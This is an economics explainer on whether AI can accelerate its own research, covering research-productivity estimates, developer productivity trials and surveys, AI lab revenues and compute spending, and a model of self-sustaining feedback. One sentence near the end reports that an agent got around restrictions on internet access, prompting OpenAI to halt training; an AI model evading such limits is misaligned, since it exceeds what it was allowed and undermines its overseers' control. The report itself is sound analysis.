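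The clearest case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. The number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. That is growth of about 35 per cent a year. By 2014, maintaining that rate took 18 times as many effective researchers as in 1971. If research effort in 1971 counts as 1 unit, each unit produced 35 percentage points of annual growth in 1971 and just under 2 in 2014.

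The same figures give β, which measures how quickly improvement gets harder. If λ is 1, research productivity falls by β per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the level of technology. A fall by a factor of 18 over 43 years is just under 7 per cent a year, and dividing that by the 35 per cent annual rise in technology gives a β of about 0.2. For the whole US economy, with TFP as the measure of technology, research productivity has fallen by about 5 per cent a year since the 1930s while technology has risen by about 1.6 per cent a year, which gives a β of about 3.1.

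| | Computer chips | US economy |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in technology per year | 35% | about 1.6% |
| Fall in research productivity per year | about 7% | about 5% |
| β | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| Effort needed to keep growth steady after technology doubles | 1.15 times | 8.6 times |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, but chips also improved far faster. Transistor density doubled more than 20 times in the period, and each doubling required only about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before. The technology of the whole economy improves by 1.6 per cent a year, so it takes more than 40 years to double.

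Both values of β would be half as large if λ were 0.5. β also depends on how technology is measured. If doubling a chip's density made the chip only 20 per cent more useful, β measured by usefulness would be about 0.8.

*Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review published by the OECD, finds considerable agreement about what the data show, despite a heated debate. There is more disagreement about the cause. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, published in Asterisk, argues that markets have become worse at turning breakthroughs into productivity growth. If that is right, a β of 3.1 overstates how much harder research has become, because TFP rises only when firms put discoveries to use. The chip estimate avoids this problem because it uses density directly.

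Research productivity normally falls, so AI could help researchers a great deal even if productivity did not rise. In the chip industry, AI that made every researcher 7 per cent more productive each year would only offset this decline. The industry could then sustain Moore's law without adding researchers, but chip density would grow at the same rate as before.

### Progress in AI software

AI software has no equivalent of transistor density. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic efficiency as the part of AI's improvement that growth in training computation doesn't explain, much as statisticians calculate TFP. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of its growth that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. They assume that research effort grows threefold a year, based on growth in laboratories' staff and the world's stock of AI chips.

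The table converts each estimate into a β by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of effort by that of efficiency, with λ set to 1. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a huge body of text.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied β |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 2.7 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 1.2 |
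| Pretraining, overall | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Whole training process, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 0.9 |
| Whole training process, higher estimate | 10 times | 0.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold figure, which puts AI software between chips and the whole economy. But one can't safely dismiss the other rows as outliers, and the choice of row strongly affects whether AI progress appears able to sustain itself.

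The gap between the first two rows points to a problem with the method. Some new algorithms help large models much more than small ones, so part of the apparent software progress also depended on bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as computation keeps up with them. A laboratory that stopped buying chips would eventually stop making progress, however good its algorithms became. An economist who had calculated software progress as a residual while the laboratory was still buying chips would not have predicted this.

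Effort is also hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues would ideally weight the growth of each input (researchers, computing for experiments, and computing for AI systems that do research) by its share of spending, but laboratories do not publish those shares. Total spending is hard to use instead because it has to be adjusted for prices, and the price of computing falls quickly while wages do not.

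OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose AI coding makes up 5 per cent of a laboratory's research spending and grows 100-fold in a year, while everything else grows threefold. Total effort grows about 3.6-fold instead of threefold. If efficiency still improves threefold, the estimate of β is about 1.2 instead of 1.

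This calculation counts AI's work as research effort. An economist could instead count only the human researchers and treat AI as a tool that makes them more productive. The choice doesn't change progress per calendar year, but it does change measured research productivity. If AI's work counts as effort, productivity may keep falling even while AI speeds up progress, whereas it may rise sharply if only humans are counted.

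### Papers and citations

Studies of earlier computer networks show that a new tool can change how scientists work without clearly speeding up research. Bitnet, which began connecting universities in 1981, let researchers exchange messages and files. In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2008) studied papers in seven engineering journals and found that universities collaborated more after joining Bitnet. Middle-ranked universities gained the most, largely by working more with top-ranked ones. In *The Diffusion of IT in Higher Education*, Winkler, Levin and Stephan (2010) found only limited evidence that new information technology had led life scientists to publish more.

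The individual gains from AI look far larger. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But research that used AI covered an almost 5 per cent narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 per cent less.

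The threefold gap doesn't measure AI's effect on a scientist's output, because well-funded and ambitious scientists are more likely to take up new methods and would probably have published more anyway. The data also go back to 1980, so much of the "AI" is specialised machine learning rather than chatbots that draft text. The narrowing is a bigger problem for inferring faster progress. If AI draws researchers towards questions that already have plenty of data, they could publish faster while neglecting the questions that would open up new fields.

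Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, come closer to measuring the effect of chatbots. They looked for signs of AI-written text in preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review, and compared how many papers authors posted before and after they seemed to start using language models. Authors on arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science, posted about a third more papers after they seemed to start. On servers for biology and social science, the increase was more than 50%.

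A before-and-after comparison removes fixed differences between authors, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that people turn to a chatbot when they have several papers to finish. Also, most research work is not writing. If a project takes twelve months, including two for writing, and AI halves the writing time, a scientist can finish 9 per cent more projects a year. The rest of a one-third increase in papers would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from old results that had not seemed worth writing up. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that polished, complex prose no longer indicates a good paper when AI has helped to write it, so editors have lost one quick way to judge the additional papers.

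One study seemed to avoid these problems by measuring discoveries directly. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that AI had helped scientists at a large company discover 44 per cent more new materials and file 39 per cent more patents. Economists discussed the paper widely. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It said it had no confidence in the origin or reliability of the data or in the truth of the research, so forecasts should not rely on the paper's figures.

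### A randomised trial with programmers

Programming makes up a large part of AI research, and it is easier to run experiments on than scientific discovery. Several early experiments found that AI helped a lot, but they used artificial tasks, such as writing a very simple web server. Studies of real work found gains of 14 to 51 per cent in lines of code, code submissions or similar counts. AI can raise all of these counts by writing longer code that does the same job, or by leading programmers to split a change into smaller pieces.

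Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, dealt with this by having programmers define each task before anyone knew whether they could use AI for it. The researchers, who work at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, recruited 16 programmers and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss for each one to decide whether to allow AI. The 246 tasks took two hours on average.

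The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. Outside experts in economics expected a saving of 39 per cent, and those in machine learning expected 38 per cent. The tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). Afterwards, the programmers still believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster.

Becker and colleagues recorded the programmers' screens, classified 143 hours of the recordings and examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, including how well the programmers knew their own code and how large and complex the projects were. These conditions are unusual, and the programmers mainly used Claude models from early 2025, which are long out of date, so the 19 per cent slowdown is no longer a good measure of AI's effect on programming. The gap of about 40 percentage points between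 the programmers' estimates and their measured times is still relevant, because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The original programmers now took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new ones took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero change.

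METR regards these results as unreliable, mainly because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and the lower pay of $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how much time they had spent on the task.

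Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the measured time saving from AI. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If she submits only the first nine, the measured saving is 5 per cent. Over all ten, AI cuts her time by about half, from 38 hours to about 19.

METR believes that its trial lost the tasks with the largest gains from AI. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found support for this in the tasks that programmers did submit. The overall speed-up was 6 per cent, but it was 12 per cent for tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 per cent for the programmer who seemed to gain the most. Even so, a 12 per cent speed-up on the tasks that looked most promising is far smaller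 than the severalfold gains that some programmers report.

### Speed and value

From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question's wording.

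Changes in speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would otherwise have taken her ten. She was ten times as fast, but if the chart wasn't worth ten hours to her, she wouldn't have built it without AI, so AI has not advanced her research by nine hours of work. METR considers value the better guide to how much somebody contributes to research, though people find it harder to estimate. To help them, the survey included several versions of the question, such as how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

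Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable a year later, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. But METR's trial found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI in spring 2025. The two groups did different work, so both findings could be right, but the trial gives good reason to doubt what respondents recalled about March 2025.

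The sample is also far from random. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and those who like AI may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the published work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

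Records of actual work don't rely on people's memories, but the same comparison is still difficult. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven of METR's technical staff did their AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast in January 2026 as they would have without AI. The paper treats this range as a soft upper bound on their true gain, since people who do a task ten times as fast with AI probably do not create ten times as much value.

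### Measures from AI laboratories

Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 of the main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, whose code is public. It had language models estimate how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors submitted more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure on 8 per cent of their working days, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. This is good evidence that they could not have done all of it by hand. But without AI they would have built less or worked differently, so Epoch AI also calls its estimates of time saved an upper bound.

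Anthropic's best-known figure is its staff's report, in the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, that AI made them about four times as productive. According to METR, this came from a poll of 130 people on the company's Slack. METR suspects that people answering such polls imagine doing all their present work without AI, including tasks they took on only because AI had made them easy. Cunningham and colleagues also think the figure is very likely an overestimate.

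*When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports that engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If the staff are also right that they get about four times as much done, output per line of code has fallen by about half. METR's survey suggests that the gain in value could be less than fourfold.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for some caution, but an increase that large is unlikely to be only a rating error. The effect on research speed is less clear. If Claude took over projects from people who then completed as many new ones as before, and Claude led 26 per cent of the new total, the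 company would complete about 35 per cent more projects. If Claude mostly leads projects that were not worth a person's time, the company gains much less.

OpenAI described a different milestone in *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026. By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and set research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

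AI companies report tests of research ability when they release models. The models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for a problem with a clear target, such as making a program run faster, but they often fail at complex debugging. Favaro and Clark also compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. This suggests that AI's judgement is improving too, although choosing well at one point in someone else's project is easier than deciding what to study for a year.

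In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, independent researchers Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 carry out entire research projects, starting from the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both sets of results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that an agent can do all of a project's engineering without producing research that experts accept.

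Anthropic has also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress, which would mean two years' worth of advances in one year. This measurement is the closest to what a forecaster needs, and it seems at first to conflict with staff members' claims that they are four times as productive.

### From faster coding to faster research

Making coding four times as fast makes research four times as fast only if research consists entirely of coding. Suppose an AI research project involves four weeks of writing and testing code, four weeks of waiting for experiments to run, and two weeks of choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If coding became four times as fast and the other steps took the same time, the project would take seven weeks instead of ten, making it about 1.4 times as fast.

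| | Without AI | Coding 4 times as fast | Coding takes no time | Coding 4 times and judgement 2 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4 weeks | 1 week | 0 weeks | 1 week |
| Experiments | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Judgement | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Total | 10 weeks | 7 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Research speed | 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The project finishes in seven weeks instead of ten, so research is about 1.4 times as fast. A fourfold gain in coding speed would double research speed only if coding took up two thirds of the project. This is the same problem as the home inspector's, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has already run into it, because Claude now produces code faster than people can review it. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude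 now writes over 90% of its code* also describes human review as the new bottleneck.

Researchers can start another project while an experiment runs, and with AI writing the code they can keep several going at once. The number of chips then limits how many experiments they can run. If a laboratory's chips are already busy 80 per cent of the time, it can run at most 25 per cent more experiments of the same size, however quickly it writes the code. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs of its products, so this limit is likely to matter.

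AI can loosen the limit by making better use of the chips. Suppose coding mistakes waste a third of experiments. An AI system that caught every mistake beforehand would give the laboratory 50 per cent more useful results from the same machines. A system with good judgement could do more, by choosing more informative experiments or finding smaller ones that answer the same question.

How much laboratories can gain in this way depends on how easily research labour can replace computing, which nobody has measured well. One attempt, which used changes in the relative prices of the two, was inconclusive. The ideal experiment would give research teams random amounts of each, but that would be very expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper approach of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

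Until somebody does this, shares of spending can give a rough answer. If a laboratory spends its money efficiently, an input's share of the budget equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. Researchers' pay has made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models, so the elasticity for their labour would be about one third. In the ten-week project, coding four times as fast cuts the staff's work from six weeks to three, so each person gets twice as much done. Doubling an input with an elasticity of one third raises research effort by 26 per cent, somewhat less than the 43 per cent implied by the project's timetable.

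The rate of progress depends on λ as well as on these two figures. Progress speeds up by 26 to 43 per cent if λ is 1, and by 12 to 20 per cent if it is 0.5. Anthropic's staff could therefore be right about their coding even if AI progress at the company is well under twice its old pace.

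## How higher output pays for more AI research

Money for AI research can come from growth in the whole economy, from AI companies' sales, or from investors who expect those sales to grow. Economic growth has recently contributed the least. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta spent $257 billion on data centres and other fixed assets in the first nine months of 2025. They spent $239 billion more in the same period a year later, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish report on the companies' accounts. The increase would have been about $13 billion if their spending had kept its share of an economy growing by 5 per cent a year in dollar terms.

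### Sales and investors

Anthropic's revenue figures are the most reliable, because the company had to publish them before it listed on the stock market. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 47 per cent from the previous quarter. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* puts the company's run rate at $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later. A run rate is a recent period's sales, often one month's, scaled up to a full year, not revenue already received.

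OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from unnamed people. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that its annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) implies sales of only about $3.8 billion in September, or $46 billion a year, if sales grew steadily through the quarter. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), a source said in October that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Mills may have reported that projection as current revenue.

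The table compares these sums with US GDP in 2026, which *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) projects at about $31.5 trillion. The capital spending figure is the companies' guidance, collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue, third quarter at an annual rate | $40 billion | 0.13% |
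| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter at an annual rate | $68 billion | 0.22% |
| Anthropic's proceeds from its listing, November 2026 | $79 billion | 0.25% |
| Capital spending planned by the four large firms for 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.3% |

The shares only give a sense of scale, because all these companies also sell and build outside the United States. Adding the rows would also count some money twice. Anthropic pays Amazon and Google for computing, and those payments help fund the two companies' data centres. Google is also one of several firms that planned to invest a combined $26 billion in Anthropic.

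Only part of a company's revenue reaches research. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, in the first nine months of 2026. That implies it spent about $19 billion, or 57 per cent of revenue, but this includes the cost of answering customers' requests.

OpenAI depends more on investors. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of quarterly revenue, so sales covered less than half of its costs. Anthropic's operating loss was only $567 million, but its listing raised more than twice its revenue for the first nine months of the year.

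Investors' expectations can change much faster than sales. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. About a month later, after technology shares fell sharply, some were considering $1.1 trillion, even though the company's run rate had risen by $10 billion in October. Investors who have already paid for several years of rapid growth also have no reason to provide more money when a good GDP figure merely confirms their forecast.

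### How long AI's share of GDP can grow

AI spending equals GDP multiplied by AI's share of it. While that share is small, AI spending can grow many times faster than the economy. If GDP stays constant, AI spending that starts at 1 per cent of GDP and triples every year reaches 27 per cent after three years. Another tripling would take it to 81 per cent, leaving 19 per cent for everything else, including food, housing and health care. Even if GDP grew by 3 per cent a year, AI's share would still be about 25 per cent after three years.

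Nobody knows the exact ceiling, but it is probably below 27 per cent. Wachter and Wachter put all US private fixed investment, from houses to factory machines, at about 17 per cent of GDP.

A richer economy speeds up AI research more once AI's share of GDP reaches its ceiling. If GDP and AI spending are both permanently 5 per cent higher, and spending is doubling every year, it reaches any given level 26 days sooner. If AI's share has stopped rising and spending grows only as fast as GDP, at 3 per cent a year, it reaches that level about 20 months sooner. But computing can keep growing faster than spending because chips get cheaper. If a dollar buys 30 per cent more computing each year, the same 5 per cent increase in spending brings a given amount of computing only about two months sooner.

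AI spending could reach such a ceiling within a few years. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending by the largest data-centre companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about 3.6 per cent of US GDP. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 per cent of GDP in the late 1990s. Two more doublings after 2027 would take AI spending above 14 per cent of GDP, close to all of today's private investment.

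Revenue has a similar limit. In a 2025 podcast, Epoch AI researchers Sevilla and Edelman estimated that AI revenue was growing roughly threefold a year and considered yearly doubling until 2030 plausible. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized sales of about $108 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Four years of doubling would bring that to $1.7 trillion, and four years of tripling to $8.7 trillion, more than a quarter of current US GDP.

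The large technology firms are also already close to spending all the cash their businesses generate. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies spent $497 billion on fixed assets and generated $498 billion from their operations. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left over. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back shares, and together with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle they issued $218 billion of bonds in the same nine months. Further growth in spending will depend more on lenders and shareholders, who may be losing patience. The largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a *Financial Times* report.

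### From computing to longer tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how a slowdown in computing would affect AI progress. They measured progress by METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months. The computing that OpenAI used for research and training also grew exponentially.

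The model makes two assumptions. First, the time horizon depends on effective compute, C × A, where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Second, algorithms improve according to the idea production function, with the compute used for experiments (E) as the only research input.

If γ (gamma) is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to effective compute, then

growth in time horizon = γ × (growth in C + growth in A)

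When E grows steadily, A eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research computing, C and E grow at the same rate, g, and the equation becomes

growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Since the time horizon and computing both grew at constant rates, γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in computing, so halving growth in computing would also halve growth in the time horizon.

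Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. These values imply that the time horizon doubles about every 7 months if computing quadruples every year. It doubles about every 14 months if computing only doubles every year, which is half the growth rate on a logarithmic scale. A single extra doubling of computing makes the time horizon about 85 per cent longer, equal to about six months of progress at the old pace, but it doesn't change the later growth rate, so a lasting speed-up requires spending to keep growing at a faster rate.

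To test whether γ is constant, they compared models from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families that used the same algorithms but different amounts of training computation. If γ is constant, time horizon plotted against computation on logarithmic scales should form a straight line, with the same slope for both families. After they allowed a different starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, a common slope explained 91 per cent of the remaining variation. The figure rose to 95 per cent when they adjusted for some models' inefficient mix of size and training data.

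This is decent evidence, though it comes from only two model families, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Many of the time horizons were also inferred from benchmark scores. More importantly, the test covers only training computation. Almost half of the predicted effect comes from algorithms improving more slowly when computing for experiments grows more slowly, and the test cannot show whether that happens. The historical trends cannot show it either, because OpenAI's staff grew steadily along with its computing. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of computing reduced growth in the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

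The forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projections of its spending on computing, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time is forecast to arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 per cent reliability on the same tasks, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. In a version where γ falls as computing grows, the delay for one-week tasks at 50 per cent reliability rises from two years to seven.

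The model assumes that only computing for experiments improves algorithms, so AI researchers cannot help, however good they become. This rules out software-only acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own improvement without more computing. It also makes money more important than it would be if AI could find better algorithms with the same chips. If AI begins to do that, the predicted delays could be much too long.

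### Spending ahead of revenue

Companies are building data centres for sales they have not yet made. Wachter and Wachter use this spending to estimate how much more productive the companies must expect AI to become. They add Oracle to the four large firms and assume that managers invest only when they expect to earn at least the cost of capital.

The calculation begins with 2022, before the boom, when the five firms invested $155 billion. If a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year and that investment only replaced it, the firms had $620 billion of equipment. From 2024 to 2027 they will have spent about $2,450 billion, including forecasts for the last two years. In the model, a firm whose AI becomes *m* times as productive wants *m* times as much equipment. It buys all the extra equipment in the first year and replaces a quarter of the new total in each of the next three:

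620 × (1.75m − 0.75) = 2,450

This gives an *m* of about 2.7. The $1,090 billion used for 2027 is an estimate, because no company had announced a spending plan for that year. If spending instead stayed at the 2026 level of $755 billion, *m* would be about 2.4, so the result doesn't depend much on that estimate.

AI made up only about 3 per cent of output before the boom, so multiplying its productivity by 2.7 raises GDP by about 5 per cent. Wachter and Wachter then add a 50 per cent chance of another boom of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

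| Scenario | Further booms | Assumed probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| "Singularity" | Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Even the moderate scenario is about eight times Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity over ten years. The higher scenarios are much less firmly based on investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 per cent probabilities because they represent the greatest uncertainty. The assumed "singularity" scenario accounts for more than half of the average gain across the three scenarios.

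The 2.7 figure is an estimate of what managers believe, and they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter point to the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, which companies built for demand that did not arrive. Competition could also lead each company to build as though it will win most of the market. In the model, the AI sector's yearly output rises by about $1.5 trillion by the end of 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales of $108 billion a year are a small part of that, though cloud services and advertising would also count towards the sector's output.

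Companies driving the AI investment boom are spending because they expect AI to raise output. A forecaster who treats the boom as independent evidence that AI will raise GDP, and then adds further investment because GDP will be higher, counts the same expectation twice. The extra output will let companies keep spending if it arrives, but if it doesn't, lenders and shareholders may withdraw, and research budgets could fall even while the economy as a whole grows.

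### Limits on what the money can buy

More money buys more research only if suppliers can provide the computing. If AI companies spend 50 per cent more on chips but factories can make only 20 per cent more of them, the price rises by 25 per cent and the companies get 20 per cent more computing. A shortage of memory or electricity has the same effect, because data centres need both as well as chips. Supply problems have already delayed some spending. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

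Building more supply takes longer as projects get larger. Epoch AI estimated lead times in a 2025 analysis:

| What a company has to do | Approximate lead time |
|---|---|
| Rent chips | Almost none |
| Buy tens of thousands of chips | Half a year |
| Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

A tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to lead times. Epoch AI expected investors to increase their spending in stages, waiting for the returns from each before paying for the next, so longer lead times would slow growth. At the rate it was growing then, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but adjusting for longer lead times moved Epoch AI's estimate to around 2035.

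Companies have since been less cautious than this argument assumed. Anthropic has committed to spending about $900 billion, almost all on computing and infrastructure, and expects to incur half of it by the end of 2030. That is 11 times its yearly run rate, so it has not waited to see the returns from each stage. Lead times can also be shorter than usual. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. But signing a contract does not guarantee that a chip factory will be built, and a company may try to cancel if its sales disappoint.

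Cancelling a data centre affects research only after it would have opened, often one to three years later. A brief panic among investors may therefore do little harm if companies continue the projects already under way, but a long one could cause a shortage of computing power that would take years to fix, even with new funding.

Higher interest rates could make it harder for data-centre developers to borrow, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026). They have less effect on the yearly cost of using chips, because most of that cost comes from wear and obsolescence. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, AI equipment must earn 40 per cent of its price each year, of which 25 points cover depreciation and 15 the return to investors. A one-point rise in the required return therefore increases the yearly cost by 2.5 per cent, compared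 with about 8 per cent for other capital. The larger danger for AI companies is that lenders refuse to finance a project at all.

Politics and safety can block spending even when money and chips are available. US export rules stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, though they can still use them remotely. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. Later in September it stopped other training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. A two-week halt to all research would lose about 4 per cent of a year's work, or less if staff and chips could do other work during it. An open-ended pause matters more, because extra funding cannot shorten it. On the day Anthropic listed, its chief executive,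 Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

### Taking chips from customers

A laboratory that cannot get more chips can still move some from serving customers to research. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that by giving training a larger share of their computing, laboratories could keep increasing the computation in their training runs fivefold a year for another one to two years, even if their total computing grew more slowly. Sevilla and Edelman added that laboratories commonly used only part of a cluster for a training run and could use the whole cluster instead.

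Moving chips from serving customers to research can postpone a slowdown, but not for long. If a laboratory uses 40 per cent of its chips for research, moving the rest there would multiply its research computing by 2.5. That equals about 14 months of growth at the 2.2-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI reported for OpenAI's computing, but the laboratory would lose all its customers. Raising the share from 40 to 50 per cent is more realistic and equals three to four months of growth. Taking chips from experiments instead would give a training run more computing but leave less for finding better algorithms.

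Serving customers can also take computing away from research. Anthropic says its AI agents need more computing than its other products, so a sudden rise in sales could leave researchers with fewer chips until new data centres open. Higher revenue could therefore slow research in the short run, even though it later pays for more.

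## When the feedback sustains itself

Suppose a new training method makes AI systems 10 per cent better than they would otherwise have been. The better systems do more research, which improves the next systems further. If each round of improvement brings half the gain of the one before, the gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and total 20 per cent. If each round brings 1.1 times the gain of the one before, the gains run 10, 11, 12.1 and keep growing.

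The strength of the feedback loop is the ratio of one round's gain to the previous round's. If it is below 1, the loop multiplies any outside gain by a fixed factor, which is 2 at a strength of 0.5 and 10 at 0.9. If it is above 1, AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of training computation stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

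The strength depends on the elasticities along the loop and on β, which measures how quickly improvement gets harder. In the idea production function, technology grows at a rate of L^λ × A^(−β). If 1 per cent better technology raises research effort by ε per cent, L is proportional to A^ε, and the growth rate is proportional to

A^(λε − β)

Growth speeds up if λε is greater than β, so λε/β measures the strength of the loop. In the illustrative table below, β is 1 and technology starts growing at 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously.

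| Strength of loop | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | 23.4 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 1.3 | 6.3 years | 5.1 years | 4.1 years | 3.4 years |

With a strength of 1.3, each doubling takes 19 per cent less time than the last, so an unlimited number of doublings would fit into about 33 years. Mathematicians call the end of that period a singularity. No real technology can become infinitely good, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

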